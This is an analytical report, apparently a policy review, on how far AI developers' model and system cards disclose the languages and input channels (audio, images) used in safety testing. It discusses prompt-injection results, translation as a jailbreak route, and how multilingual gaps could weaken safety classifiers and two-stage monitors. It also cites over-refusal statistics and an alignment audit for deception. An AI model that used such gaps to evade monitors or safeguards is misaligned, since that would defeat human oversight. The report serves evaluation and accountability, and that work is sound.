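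Part of the new card's safety section closely follows the Llama 4 card, including the sentence about dedicated benchmarks for particular capabilities. In the Llama 4 card, that sentence ended with examples, including "multilingual". Meta dropped the examples from the new card, which also lacks the earlier passage on child safety tests in several languages. This may only be an editing decision, but the new card contains even less about the languages of its safety tests than the Llama 4 card.

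The Muse Glimmer model card reports a test in which attackers hid instructions in material that an AI agent reads while doing a task. The attacks succeeded 28.4% of the time against Muse Glimmer, 25.6% against Google's Gemma 4 31B and 40.3% against Alibaba's Qwen3.6-27B. The card doesn't specify a language for this test, so readers can't tell whether an instruction hidden in a Turkish email would work more often than one in English.

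Two months later, Meta published the technical report *Muse Glimmer 30B* (2026), which puts the number of supported languages at about 140 and refers readers to an appendix for the list. Muse Glimmer scored 60.4 on a multilingual capability benchmark of agent tasks, ahead of Qwen3.6-27B at 45.0 and Gemma 4 31B at 37.5.

The meaning of "supported" seems to have changed over this period. For Llama 3.1, it meant that a language had met a threshold for safety and helpfulness, and a list of eight languages that had to meet such a threshold is more informative than a list of 140 that did not. The Muse Glimmer team mentions its list in a section on training data, and Meta had written in August that it had not evaluated every language in that data.

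### Gemma 4: over 140 languages, two tested channels

Google DeepMind's model card for Gemma 4, an open-weight family, gives two figures for language support. The introduction says the models support more than 140 languages. Further down, the card describes "out-of-the-box support" for more than 35 and training on more than 140. It doesn't name the languages in either group, so a developer working in Amharic can't tell whether that language is in the smaller group, the larger one or neither.

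All five sizes of Gemma 4 take text and images, and can process up to a minute of video as a series of frames. Three sizes also take up to 30 seconds of audio, and Google DeepMind suggests using them for "voice-driven interactions".

Google DeepMind reports that all sizes produced "minimal policy violations" with both text and image input, did much better than earlier Gemma models, and rarely refused acceptable requests. It gives no rates, names no languages, and reports no safety results for audio or video. On the disclosure scale, the card is at level 0 for languages, audio and video. Text and images are at level 3 because one general finding covers both.

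Google DeepMind ran these tests without safety filters, which is the right choice for an open-weight model because many people who download it will not install any. The company also states that Gemma 4 undergoes the same safety evaluations as its proprietary Gemini models. For Gemini 3.1 Pro, these included an automated check "across multiple languages", so Google DeepMind may well have tested Gemma in several languages too, although the Gemma card does not confirm it.

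The Gemma Team's *Gemma 4 Technical Report* (2026) repeats the safety findings almost unchanged but covers speech capabilities in much more detail. It reports how accurately the models transcribe 12 named languages, including Hindi, Korean and Arabic, and how well they translate speech from seven languages into English. The Gemma Team therefore had recordings and scoring methods for spoken Hindi, but it published no results on how the models respond to harmful requests in spoken Hindi.

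In May 2026, Google DeepMind's card described four model sizes, two of which took audio. By July the company had added a fifth, the 12B model, which processes sound in a new way. It has no separate audio encoder, and raw sound goes almost directly into the language model. The paragraph on safety results did not change, so its phrase "across all model sizes" now covered five models instead of four. Google DeepMind may have run every test on the 12B model before updating the card, but the updated card adds no safety information about it.

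### DeepSeek, Qwen and Kimi

Chinese companies make many of the most widely used open-weight models. Their technical reports mostly cover model development and performance. Some also include safety tests, and two from 2025 are fairly specific about languages.

For its July 2025 report on Kimi K2, a text model, Moonshot AI red-teamed the model with an automated tool that generated attacks for many combinations of harm and attack method. It ran three prompts per combination in English, and three more in Chinese where the tool supported both languages. It combined the results, which puts the report at level 3. Three prompts are too few to measure a failure rate for any one combination, but the report makes clear which two languages the results apply to.

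In September 2025, DeepSeek published a safety report with its *Nature* paper on R1, a text-only reasoning model. For the report, it translated a Chinese and English safety test into 50 languages, far more than Meta had covered for Llama 3.1. It also tested its models with and without the risk control system that screens conversations on its own service, and published results showing how much difference the system makes. People who download the weights do not get that system automatically, and DeepSeek advised them to add something similar, leaving part of the protection to deployers as Meta had.

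Alibaba's Qwen team has put more of its multilingual safety work into a separate product. Its Qwen3 models cover 119 languages, and Qwen3Guard, a safeguard classifier it released in 2025, covers 119 languages and dialects. This coverage is valuable to anyone deploying a model in a less common language. But the classifier protects only those who install it, and its scores do not show how a Qwen chat model behaves without it.

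All these companies have since released newer models. Results for Kimi K2 and R1 do not describe Kimi K3 or DeepSeek V4, so a developer choosing a model should look for tests of the exact version. Competitors sometimes publish these. Meta's card for Muse Glimmer, for instance, includes Kimi K3's scores on several tests of biology and chemistry knowledge that could help someone make a weapon. These tests measure the model's knowledge but not whether it would refuse to share it.

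### How much a supported list is worth

When a model card lists supported languages, readers can check whether a safety failure occurred in one of them. Meta's list for Llama 4 includes Tagalog but not Swahili. If the model helped with a crime when asked in Tagalog, it would have failed in a language Meta chose to support. Meta could say that the same failure in Swahili was out of scope, and a developer could have known this before building anything. A similar failure in Gemma 4 is harder to assess because Google DeepMind does not name the model's supported languages.

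The list of supported languages has almost no effect on what the model does. Meta's suggested system prompt for Llama 4 names the 12 languages, then instructs the model to respond in whatever language the user speaks. It doesn't instruct the model to decline or warn users when they write in an unsupported language, so someone who writes in Swahili will probably get an answer in Swahili.

A model's language abilities can also extend beyond its training data. The documents for Llama 4 and Gemma 4 both report a test in which the model reads a grammar book for Kalamang, a language with fewer than 200 speakers, in its prompt and then translates to and from the language. The Llama 4 card limits support to 12 other languages, but it reports that the larger model scored 54.0 from English into Kalamang after reading half the book, on a 100-point scale of overlap with a correct translation.

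Meta's usage policy withholds the rights to its multimodal Llama models from companies and individuals based in the EU. Its language limit is much less strict, since the FAQ expressly allows fine-tuning for unsupported languages as long as developers follow the licence and the usage policy. This is probably better than a ban, which would be hard to enforce and would mostly stop people who want to build something useful in a language that large companies have neglected.

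One can reasonably argue that deployers should be responsible for the remaining languages, since a company in Nairobi knows more than Meta does about its own users and about Swahili slang, local scams and the insults that start fights. But safety testing requires a large set of harmful prompts, fluent graders and a baseline to compare against, and a small company may have only the fluent speakers. When someone runs the model on a laptop, they are both deployer and user, and nobody is likely to test it.

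Making deployers responsible for safety in unsupported languages would be fairer if developers shared more of what they know. For Llama 3.1, Meta published separate safety results for the eight supported languages, which gave deployers a standard to measure a ninth against. For Llama 4, Meta made deployers responsible for 188 unsupported languages but published no safety score for any of the 12 supported ones.

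## Anthropic's system cards, 2025 and 2026

Anthropic's card for Claude Fable 5.1 is nearly the opposite of Meta's for Llama 4. Anthropic doesn't list the languages Claude supports, but it names seven in which it tested the model's response to harmful requests, and it publishes the result as a single average. It describes most of its other safety tests without mentioning a language.

### A card with every release

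Anthropic released a system card with Claude 4 in May 2025 and another for Claude Opus 4.5 in November 2025. Between May 28 and September 1, 2026, it published five more, starting with the card for Opus 4.8 and ending with the one for Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1.

Rates from different cards are hard to compare because Anthropic keeps changing its tests. It added election tests in the cards for Opus 4.7 and Opus 5, and for Fable 5.1 it replaced its test of influence operations, such as networks of fake accounts. Anthropic warns that routine updates like these make its figures for older models differ from those it first published.

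The overall rate also depends on which languages are tested. If a developer dropped the language its model handled worst, the average would rise even if the model had not improved. In the Fable 5.1 card, Anthropic doesn't state when it settled on its seven languages or whether it once used others, so readers have to compare older cards to trace the list's history.

Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026), dated November 9, announced the successor to Fable 5.1, with improvements in coding, reasoning and vision. The new model has its own system card, and the Fable 5.1 results below do not describe it. The sections on harmlessness and agents keep the same section numbers as in September, according to the outline in *Fable and Mythos 5.2* (2026), a review by the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz.

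### Seven languages and 16 policy areas

Anthropic's single-turn tests use one set of harmful requests and one set of acceptable requests on sensitive subjects. Both sets cover 16 areas of its usage policy in Arabic, English, French, Hindi, Korean, Mandarin Chinese and Russian.

The card has results for five models, listed here in order of release. The API figures are for the models without a system prompt. Mythos 5 is not available on claude.ai.

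| Model (2026) | Harmless response rate, API | Harmless response rate, claude.ai | Over-refusal, API | Over-refusal, claude.ai |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mythos 5 (June) | 97.09% | – | 0.03% | – |
| Fable 5 (June) | 96.94% | 99.54% | 0.01% | 0.59% |
| Sonnet 5 (June) | 96.67% | 99.20% | 0.59% | 1.54% |
| Opus 5 (July) | 96.34% | 98.54% | 0.09% | 0.47% |
| Fable 5.1 (September) | 94.67% | 99.53% | 0% | 0.34% |

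On the API, each release had a lower harmless response rate than the one before, and the drop from Opus 5 to Fable 5.1 was the largest. There is no such trend on claude.ai.

Anthropic attributes most of the gap between Fable 5.1 and Opus 5 to illegal drugs, and smaller parts to disordered eating and targeted violence. In one case the model declined to give an injection dose, then described how to inject more safely. Some people who work in drug treatment would call that good advice, and Anthropic says its grading is deliberately strict.

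This explanation helps readers understand what kind of failure produced the number, but it divides the failures only by subject. Anthropic could also sort the same replies by language, which would show whether the model gives away more detail in, say, Russian than in English.

Anthropic also publishes only an average for claude.ai, so a reader can't tell whether the site's instructions reduced failures equally in all seven languages.

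The seven languages use six scripts and include several of the most widely spoken in the world. However, they leave out Spanish, Portuguese, Bengali, Indonesian and Japanese, and none of them is a low-resource language. The academic studies from 2023 found that harmful answers were most common in low-resource languages, so Anthropic's set probably omits the languages in which failures are most likely. Anthropic doesn't explain how it chose the seven.

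### How an average can hide a weak language

Suppose a developer sends a model 1,000 harmful prompts in each of seven languages, and the model assists with 373 of the 7,000. Its harmless response rate is 94.67%, the same as Fable 5.1's on the API. The rest of this example is invented and doesn't describe any real language or model.

| Scenario | Failures in each of six languages | Failures in the seventh | Overall harmless response rate | Rate in the seventh language |
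|---|---|---|---|---|
| Similar results everywhere | 53 | 55 | 94.67% | 94.5% |
| One weak language | 30 | 193 | 94.67% | 80.7% |
| The next version of the model | 15 | 250 | 95.14% | 75.0% |

The first two scenarios give the same published number, but in the second, a harmful request succeeds more than six times as often in the seventh language as in any of the others. In the third, the next version of the model is better in six languages and worse in the seventh, and the developer could truthfully report that its overall rate had gone up.

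An overall rate can hide an even larger gap between languages when they have unequal numbers of prompts. Suppose 4,000 of the 7,000 prompts are in English and each of the other languages has 500. If the model is harmless 97% of the time in English and in five other languages, the remaining language has 178 failures out of 500, a harmless rate of 64.4%. Anthropic doesn't state how it divided its prompts among the seven languages.

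The overall harmless response rate limits how low the rate in any one language can be. Let *R* be the overall rate, *r* the rate in one language, and *w* that language's share of the prompts. One language can't have more failures than the whole test, so *w*(1 − *r*) is at most 1 − *R*, which means *r* is at least 1 − (1 − *R*)/*w*.

With an even split, *w* is 1/7. The lowest possible rate for any one language is then 62.7% on the API, which is a weak guarantee, and 96.7% on claude.ai. A near-perfect average therefore gives much more information about each language than a lower one. The clearest case is the over-refusal rate of 0% on the API, since a model that declined no acceptable requests overall declined none in any language.

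Anthropic probably has enough data to publish a separate rate for each language. It doesn't give the number of prompts, but it reports a margin of error of 0.73 percentage points for the API result. If this is an ordinary 95% interval on independent responses, it corresponds to about 3,600 responses, or roughly 520 per language if they are split evenly. The margin for a single language would be about two points, which is too wide to rank French against Russian but narrow enough to detect a language with a rate of 81%.

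### Knowledge in 42 languages

Anthropic tested Fable 5.1's knowledge in far more languages than the seven used in its safety tests, covering the 42 languages of Global MMLU and the 11 of MILU. Global MMLU includes all seven safety-test languages. Its other 35 languages contributed to a published knowledge score but were not used in the main tests of harmful requests.

Some of this gap exists because replies to harmful requests are harder to grade than multiple-choice answers. But a model that scores 94% across 42 languages could probably do much of the translating and grading itself. Fluent speakers would need to check a sample, because a grader built on the same model might miss the same things.

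Knowledge scores can't replace the missing safety results. Fable 5.1 scored 1.5 points higher than Opus 5 on Global MMLU, but its harmless response rate on the API was 1.67 points lower.

The knowledge scores are also averages, and a low score in one language lowers an average over 42 languages less than an average over seven. If the model scored 96.3% in 41 languages and zero in the last, it would still average 94.0%. A gap that large is unlikely, but the published figure does not show how much worse the model is in Chichewa than in French.

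A search of the card for "multilingual" also returns SWE-bench Multilingual, which tests coding in multiple programming languages.

### Which safety tests state a language

The table covers what Anthropic states where it describes each test. The levels are those of the disclosure scale.

| Evaluation | Languages stated | Level |
|---|---|---|
| Single-turn harmful and acceptable requests | Seven, named | 3 |
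| Single-turn child safety, self-harm and disordered eating | "All tested languages" | 3 |
| Multi-turn conversations, including child safety and self-harm | None | 0 |
| Political even-handedness | None | 0 |
| Bias questions | None; the examples shown are in English | 0 |
| Election integrity | None | 0 |
| Malicious use of coding and computer-use agents | None | 0 |
| Prompt injection | None | 0 |
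| Biological and chemical risk | None | 0 |
| Cyber safeguard classifiers | None | 0 |
| Alignment audit | Mostly English | 1 |

For child safety, self-harm and disordered eating, "all tested languages" presumably means the seven named a few pages earlier. The results are pooled in the same way. Without a system prompt, the harmless response rate was 99.90% for child safety, 99.30% for self-harm and 95.69% for disordered eating.

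The missing language statement matters most for the multi-turn tests, because the model performed much worse in long conversations. On suicide and self-harm, it behaved appropriately throughout in only 60% (±14 points) of conversations on the API, compared with 94% on claude.ai. This measure is stricter than the single-turn one, since one bad reply can make a whole conversation count as a failure, but it is closer to how someone in distress might use a chatbot.

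In these tests, Anthropic's policy experts describe a user's character, aims and tactics, and Claude Opus 4.6 plays the user. Running the same conversation in Korean might require little more than an extra line in the description, but grading it well would take more work. On claude.ai, the system prompt directs Claude to refer people with signs of disordered eating to the helpline of the National Alliance for Eating Disorders, a US organisation. A grader in Seoul would need to check whether the model offered a service the user could call.

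The tests of political even-handedness and bias also depend on local knowledge. The political test has 1,350 pairs of prompts with opposing views on 150 topics, and Fable 5.1 scored 98.3% for even-handedness on the API. The bias test, BBQ, uses questions in which a stereotype might suggest the wrong answer, such as whether a 78-year-old or a 22-year-old was forgetful. It was written for English speakers in the US, so a model could do well on it and still repeat stereotypes about caste or ethnic groups in Nigeria.

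Anthropic based its 600 single-turn election prompts on patterns in real use, so some may well be in languages other than English. The model responded harmlessly to 99.67% of the harmful prompts on the API, but a reader can't tell which countries' voters this result applies to.

Anthropic relies heavily on classifiers to guard against misuse for hacking. A probe monitors the model's internal activity and passes suspicious traffic to a second model, which helps decide whether to block the conversation. The classifiers got the top score in Anthropic's test of whether they catch harmful requests. Outside testers also tried to get past them, including one firm, 10a Labs, which sent more than 6,700 prompts and obtained nothing it could turn into a weapon. Anthropic doesn't say what language was used in either test.

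A probe of this kind may carry over to other languages better than a filter that uses only the text, since models seem to represent some ideas similarly across languages, but it would still need testing. False alarms also matter, because on most interfaces, requests to Fable 5.1 that are flagged for hacking are passed to an older model, Opus 4.8. If the classifiers raised more false alarms in Arabic, Arabic speakers would get the older model more often.

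Anthropic is most candid about language in its alignment audit, which looks for behaviour such as deceiving users or getting around human approval. An AI investigator probes the model in about 4,100 sessions, and another model scores them. In a list of the audit's blind spots, Anthropic acknowledges that most sessions are in English and that the scores therefore underweight any misbehaviour more common in other languages.

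This disclosure is close to what OpenAI wrote about GPT-4 in 2023 and is at the same low level on the scale for the same reason. It is still more helpful than no disclosure. The audit measures, for instance, whether the model repeats false claims favoured by governments with poor records on free speech. A model might well do this more in the language in which a government publishes its claims, and a mostly English audit would tend to miss it.

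Anthropic opens the card's section on model welfare, which examines the model's apparent preferences and distress, by stating that it ran the evaluations in English, though the AI interviewer sometimes switched languages. It could state the language just as briefly in the rest of the card, where it already specifies which configuration of the model it tested and often whether the model could reason before answering.

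### Safety with image input

Anthropic reports several tests of how well Fable 5.1 reads images. On Chartography, a test of specialised charts, the model scored 42.6% without tools and 86.2% with tools such as image cropping. The system card's section on harmful requests does not give a separate harmless response rate for prompts that contain an image. OpenAI published refusal rates for image input in 2023.

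In the section's one finding about images, reviewers noticed that when users shared pictures of their bodies, the model was more willing than Mythos 5 to comment on their health based on their shape or size. Anthropic calls this a minor regression and reports that the claude.ai system prompt reduced it, but gives no rate for either model.

The biological risk tests also include the Virology Capabilities Test, which has questions with images. The model scored 0.58, against an average of 0.221 for human experts. The test measures what the model knows about viruses, but not whether the released model would refuse to help someone who uploaded a photo of a laboratory setup.

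Anthropic's most detailed safety evidence involving images concerns prompt injection, the kind of hidden-instruction attack that Meta tested on Muse Glimmer. The security company Gray Swan ran 1,804 attacks on several models. The table gives the chance that an attacker succeeds against Fable 5.1 within 15 attempts.

| What the agent was doing | Chance of a successful attack |
|---|---|
| Using a computer through its graphical interface | 4.1% |
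| Coding | 0.3% |
| Using other software tools | 0.0% |

Agents generally see a graphical interface through screenshots, so the work that depends most on images was also the most vulnerable to attack. The images may not be the cause, since the tasks and attacks differ in other ways. Older models answered some of the requests, but Anthropic found that attacks succeeded about equally often against them and Fable 5.1, so the use of older models probably doesn't explain the difference.

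A separate test used 110 web-browsing environments, where the model encountered the attack in a screenshot or in the text of a page. The attack succeeded in 2.64% of attempts without extra safeguards and in none with Anthropic's strongest safeguards. Anthropic names both channels but gives one combined rate, so the result is level 3 for channels.

These tests cover attacks on the user by a third party through a web page or document. They do not cover cases where the user has harmful intentions and puts the request in a picture. A model could be good at ignoring instructions hidden in a screenshot and still answer a handwritten question that it would refuse if typed.

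### "Output quality varies by language" and "Claude outputs text only"

Anthropic describes Claude's general scope in a few short sentences near the start of the card. One of them, "Output quality varies by language," is true of every large language model. Neither that sentence nor the averages later in the card identify the languages in which users may get worse answers. A Tamil speaker can't tell from the card whether Claude's answers are worse in Tamil, or by how much.

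The sentence is also about quality, which most readers would take to mean accuracy and fluency. A fluent, accurate answer to a harmful request would count as high quality in that sense, even though it is a safety failure. Anthropic does not similarly state that safety may vary by language, although its remark about the alignment audit implies that it might.

Unlike Meta, which lists languages for Llama 4, Anthropic describes Claude as multilingual without limiting the claim to particular languages. This helps users because Anthropic can't dismiss a failure in any language as out of scope, but a business can't tell from the card which languages Anthropic is willing to vouch for.

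The statement "Claude outputs text only" is much more precise. It gives Anthropic a good reason to skip the tests for voice imitation and abusive images that OpenAI had to run on models that speak or draw. It also implies that a separate program turns Claude's text into sound when a customer hears it speak.

However, other software can turn the model's text into other kinds of output and into actions. In one of the card's benchmarks, the model writes programs that produce three-dimensional industrial parts. As an agent, it can click buttons, send messages and change files. Anthropic tests some of these uses separately, and the model refused 85.71% of the tasks in a set of 112 malicious computer tasks.

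The sentence covers only the model's outputs. The same introductory passage does not list the inputs the model accepts, so readers have to infer from the later tests that Fable 5.1 can take images.

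## OpenAI's system cards, 2025 and 2026

OpenAI now tests its text models on hard conversations drawn from real use, and its voice models partly on recordings of real users. These tests are more realistic than the adapted ones it used in 2023 and 2024. They may include many languages, but OpenAI doesn't name them. Its main 2026 system card also omits the per-language exam scores that OpenAI was still publishing in 2025.

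### The multilingual table drops out

The multilingual section of OpenAI's GPT-5 system card, published in August 2025, had a table of scores for each language on a professionally translated version of MMLU, a knowledge test. For GPT-4, OpenAI had used a machine translation service to translate the test. OpenAI published the same kind of table for its open-weight gpt-oss models, also in August, and for gpt-oss-safeguard, the classifiers it built from them, in October.

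The GPT-6 Astra card, from September 2026, has 36 tables, and none compares languages. OpenAI reports how well the model attacks web browsers, debugs research code and predicts the evolution of viruses. The only languages it names in the body of the card are programming languages, such as C++ and Rust. The two appendices it added later that month don't name any human languages either. One covers the smaller models GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna, and the other covers dots, agents that run continuously and handle tasks such as email.

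This provisionally puts the card's safety tests at level 0 for languages. OpenAI made its clearest statement about GPT-4's languages in a footnote, so confirming that the Astra card has no such statement would require checking its footnotes too. OpenAI also relies on older cards for some of its methods. It introduced the image tests with ChatGPT agent in 2025 and the Production Benchmarks in earlier system cards, and it refers readers to the GPT-5.6 card for the safeguards on GPT-6 Sol and Luna.

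OpenAI retires tests when its models score close to the maximum, which may be why it left out the exam scores. The Astra card lists several tests dropped for this reason, but the translated MMLU is not among them. Although the exam scores did not measure safety, they showed roughly which languages a model was weak in. This helps in interpreting safety results, because a model that barely understands a language can appear safe in it simply by giving useless answers.

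By November 24, OpenAI's *Deployment safety* page listed an addendum to the Astra card for GPT-6.1 Terra, two October updates on GPT-6 Sol and Luna, and a card for the voice model GPT-Live-1.1. It had no entry for GPT-6.2 Astra, a later version of the main model, although a card may exist elsewhere. The September results do not cover any of these newer versions.

### Production Benchmarks

OpenAI's main test of how Astra handles harmful requests is the Production Benchmarks, a set of conversations that represent challenging examples from real use of OpenAI's products. OpenAI introduced them because its models were scoring near the maximum on its older "Standard" tests. It built the new set around cases where its existing models did not yet respond ideally. The score is the share of cases in which the model's response and actions stay within OpenAI's safety policies.

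Real ChatGPT conversations could be very good material for testing languages, because people write in many languages, switch between them mid-sentence and use slang that a translator would never put in a test. A sample could easily cover more than Anthropic's seven languages without anyone planning it. It could also be almost entirely in English, if OpenAI filtered the data by language or if most of its reviewers read only English. OpenAI's description is not detailed enough to show which is the case.

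Choosing hard cases makes the mix of languages even more difficult to guess. If OpenAI's older models failed more often in Bengali than in English, a set built around failures would contain more Bengali than ordinary use does. But OpenAI's classifiers and reviewers first had to notice those failures, and if they were worse at spotting bad answers in Bengali, the set would contain less of it.

As with Anthropic's average, the overall score can hide a decline in one language, especially one with few conversations. Suppose 60 of 1,000 conversations are in Hindi and the safe rate in Hindi falls from 90% to 70%. The overall score drops by 1.2 percentage points, which is within the usual margin of error for a test of this size. OpenAI's summary that Astra performed "on par with or better than" GPT-5.6 Sol across all safety evaluations could therefore be accurate even if the model got worse for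 Hindi speakers.

OpenAI could report the number of conversations in each language with little effort and without changing the test, because programs that identify the language of a text need little computing power and work well for most widely used languages. Reporting a separate score for each language would take more care, since some languages would have too few conversations for a reliable rate. But the counts alone would let readers see whether a result applied to Hindi, for example.

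### How the other Astra tests divide their results

OpenAI usually explains where its prompts came from and breaks down the results by subject or severity. In the body of the card, it doesn't state a language for any of the tests below.

| Test | Source of the prompts | How OpenAI divides the results |
|---|---|---|
| Users under 18 | Difficult examples derived from real use | Six types of harm |
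| Extended conversations about mental health | Simulated users who push the model towards unsafe replies | Mental health, emotional reliance, self-harm |
| Jailbreaks, fixed set | Attacks written by other AI models | Biology, violence and hacking, partly by severity |
| Biology refusals | Synthetic prompts, red teaming and real use | Severe, dual-use and benign requests |
| Malicious emails sent to dots | Attacks written by an AI model | One overall result |

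Translating a request into another language is a well-known jailbreak, so the jailbreak tests may cover other languages by accident. OpenAI had AI attackers write prompts that would get past its earlier models. On the fixed set, Astra refused between 91.5% and 98.3% of the attacks, depending on the category. Half of the prompts came from an attacker that OpenAI had not used to produce training data, a sensible way to check whether the model had only learned to recognise one attacker's habits. An attacker might discover that a request works better in a language such as Zulu, but only a description of the prompts would show whether any attacker tried this.

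The email test concerns a product that reads whatever arrives in the user's inbox. In each of 100 runs, OpenAI sent the agent 500 simulated emails, of which 166 were attacks, and no attack succeeded. In a second version, the attacker kept rewriting an email after seeing how the agent responded, and all 2,638 valid attempts failed. These results are strong, but only for whichever languages the emails were in. A real attacker could write in a language the user can't read, which would make it harder for the user to judge the email when the agent asked whether to go ahead.

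A system card can report results from a multilingual test without mentioning that it includes languages other than English. OpenAI described HealthBench, its test of health conversations, as multilingual when it introduced the test in 2025. The Astra card describes HealthBench only as a test of health performance and safety, and gives the model a score of 58.3, against 57.0 for GPT-5.6 Sol.

OpenAI's length adjustment for this score may also favour some languages. An answer of 2,000 characters gets no adjustment. Longer answers lose 2.99 points for every extra 500 characters, and shorter ones gain points at the same rate. OpenAI refers readers to a separate paper for the full method. Chinese takes far fewer characters than English to express the same thing. If a 2,000-character English answer took 600 characters in Chinese, the Chinese version would gain about 8 points for identical content.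 The effect on the overall score would be small if few answers are in Chinese, but it would matter much more in a comparison between languages.

### Requests that combine text and images

OpenAI reports that Astra generally scored higher than GPT-5.6 Sol on its tests of disallowed requests that combine text with an image. Astra scored lower on hate, but the difference was not statistically significant. In the appendix, OpenAI reports that GPT-6 Sol and Luna did significantly better than their predecessors on erotic content and not significantly worse in any category.

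Wizwand's *Multimodal Safety Evaluation on ChatGPT image input safety evaluations*, a page that collects benchmark results, lists the percentage of safe responses for the GPT-5 generation in six categories. These scores were already high in 2025.

| Type of harm | GPT-4o | o3 | GPT-5 main | GPT-5 thinking |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hate | 98.9 | 93.5 | 98.6 | 96.8 |
| Extremism | 96.4 | 96.2 | 99.1 | 98.0 |
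| Illicit content | 94.6 | 97.2 | 98.6 | 98.8 |
| Attack planning | 95.6 | 98.0 | 100 | 100 |
| Self-harm | 98.0 | 98.2 | 99.7 | 99.6 |
| Erotic content | 99.5 | 98.7 | 99.4 | 99.4 |

Hate was the weakest category for both o3 and GPT-5 thinking, the two models that reason at length before answering, and Astra's performance also declined in this category. The differences are small and may be chance. Still, judging hateful images depends heavily on local knowledge, as OpenAI's red teamers found in 2023 when GPT-4V missed the modern meaning of a Templar cross. Judging a meme with a Burmese caption requires reading Burmese and identifying whom the joke targets.

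A request that combines text and an image can involve two languages, one typed by the user and one written in the image. OpenAI's image results are at level 4 for channels because OpenAI reports them separately from its text results, but at level 0 for languages because it names neither language. The published results may or may not cover, for example, a person in Jakarta who photographs an Indonesian leaflet and asks about it in English.

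The image tests also cover only some of the harms OpenAI worries about. One of its biology tests has 322 questions about problems in virology experiments, and some of the questions include a picture. Astra answered 55.78% correctly, well above the average for human experts, which suggests it could be useful to someone who uploads a photo of a failed experiment. Astra responded safely to 99.8% of the most severe requests in OpenAI's biology refusal test, but OpenAI doesn't state whether any of those requests included an image.

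### The warning in the gpt-oss-safeguard report

In its October 2025 report on gpt-oss-safeguard, OpenAI warned that the models' exam scores in 14 languages did not directly measure how well they classify content. A developer gives one of these models a written policy and a piece of content, and the model reasons about whether the content breaks the policy. OpenAI did not intend the models to be used as chatbots, but it ran chatbot tests, including the exam, because the public weights allowed anyone to use them that way.

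The warning lets developers know that the question is open, but it doesn't replace the missing result. OpenAI could likewise state in the Astra card which languages the Production Benchmarks contain, or that it has not checked.

OpenAI uses a two-stage monitor to catch misuse of Astra in biology, chemistry and hacking. Fast classifiers first decide whether a conversation touches on one of these subjects. If any of them flags it, a slower model, which OpenAI describes as similar to gpt-oss-safeguard, decides whether to block the response. OpenAI's 2025 warning applies quite closely here, because good exam scores in a language would not show that such a monitor works in that language.

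Because the monitor has two stages, a weakness in a language can compound. To use invented numbers, if the first stage catches 98% of dangerous conversations in English and the second blocks 95% of those, the monitor stops about 93%. If the rates in another language were 80% and 85%, it would stop only 68%. Some of OpenAI's first-stage classifiers read the model's internal activity, as Anthropic's probe does, so their performance may drop less in other languages. OpenAI reports the performance of the whole system but doesn't describe a test of this in its account of the monitor.

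### GPT-Live: recordings of real users

In July 2026, OpenAI released GPT-Live-1 and a smaller version, GPT-Live-1 mini, to replace the models behind ChatGPT's Advanced Voice Mode. The new models can listen and speak at the same time, so users can interrupt them. OpenAI's *GPT-Live System Card* (2026) is only five pages long, but it describes testing that improves on the 2024 voice tests, which relied largely on written prompts read aloud by a speech program.

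For one of the new tests, OpenAI used recordings from people who had agreed to share their voice conversations. It removed personal details, transcribed the audio, generated the model's response and judged whether that response was safe. For the other test, it generated prompts from its safety policies and converted them to speech. The table compares the full-size models. Scores are out of 1, and higher is safer.

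| Type of harm | Real recordings, Advanced Voice Mode | Real recordings, GPT-Live-1 | Synthetic speech, Advanced Voice Mode | Synthetic speech, GPT-Live-1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sexual content | 0.96 | 0.97 | 0.76 | 0.97 |
| Illicit behaviour | 0.74 | 0.97 | 0.63 | 0.97 |
| Mental health | 0.90 | 0.90 | 0.57 | 0.84 |
| Personal data | 0.96 | 0.96 | 0.90 | 0.97 |
| Emotional reliance | 0.88 | 0.82 | 0.72 | 0.91 |
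| Self-harm | 0.89 | 0.96 | 0.72 | 0.98 |
| Hate | – | – | 0.87 | 1.00 |
| Gore | – | – | 0.61 | 0.97 |

GPT-Live-1 did better in every category on synthetic speech. On real recordings, its results were mixed. It improved a great deal on illicit behaviour but fell from 0.88 to 0.82 on emotional reliance, a drop that OpenAI says was not statistically significant. OpenAI explains that real conversations are often longer and more ambiguous, with users who keep pushing the model towards an unsafe answer.

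Some of the improvement may come from how OpenAI chose the prompts. It built the real-recordings test around cases that the older models had not handled ideally, and aimed the synthetic test at areas where it thought its existing models were weakest. A new model that was no safer overall but failed on different prompts would still tend to do better than the old one on these tests. The gains on illicit behaviour are probably too large for this to explain fully, but the smaller differences call for more caution.

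OpenAI transcribed the real recordings and then generated the responses, but it doesn't state whether GPT-Live received the original audio or the transcripts. It does state that the model received audio for the synthetic prompts. If the model received only transcripts of the real recordings, the test would cover what people say to a voice assistant but not their tone, accents or background noise. Poor transcription could also make a model look safer than it is, for example by turning a harmful request in Hausa into a meaningless sentence.

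If the model received the recordings as audio, they could be the best evidence any developer has on spoken safety outside English. People would have been speaking naturally in their own languages, which avoids the need to find a natural-sounding speech program for each one. OpenAI breaks down the results only by type of harm, so the card doesn't show whether the recordings include spoken Hindi or how the model responded to it.

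### Less detail about languages than in 2024

OpenAI also had internal and external red teamers "across languages" test GPT-Live without any protections outside the model. They first tested a version with no safety training as a baseline, then tested twice more as OpenAI improved the model. They tried childlike voices, impersonation, scams and distorted audio. OpenAI found that sexual content, emotional reliance and self-harm needed the most work, while the model's behavior on voice cloning already complied with OpenAI's policies.

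| | GPT-4o card, 2024 | GPT-Live card, 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Main source of spoken prompts | Written tests converted to speech | Real recordings, and new prompts converted to speech |
| Comparison of text and speech | Yes | No |
| Red teamers | More than 100 | Number not given |
| Rounds of red teaming | Four | A baseline and two more |
| Languages of the red teamers | 45, unnamed | "Across languages" |
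| Disclosure level for languages in red teaming | 2 | 1 |

The GPT-4o card's figure of 45 languages covered only those the testers spoke, but it was more specific than the 2026 card's "across languages", which could mean two languages or fifty. OpenAI may have had more multilingual testers in 2026 than in 2024, and nothing in the 2026 card suggests that it had fewer, but it published less about them. For the two tests with scores, the 2026 card is at level 0 for languages and level 4 for audio.

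GPT-Live's launch announcement, reposted under the heading *OpenAI News*, contains more information about languages than the results in the safety card. OpenAI wrote that it had optimised the model for some of ChatGPT's most popular languages, and that in others the model might have a non-native accent or gaps in fluency. Like Anthropic's remark that output quality varies by language, this warning is about quality, not safety. A footnote in the safety card provides a link for the languages ChatGPT supports, but the link leads to a help article on changing the language setting, which does not show what OpenAI tested.

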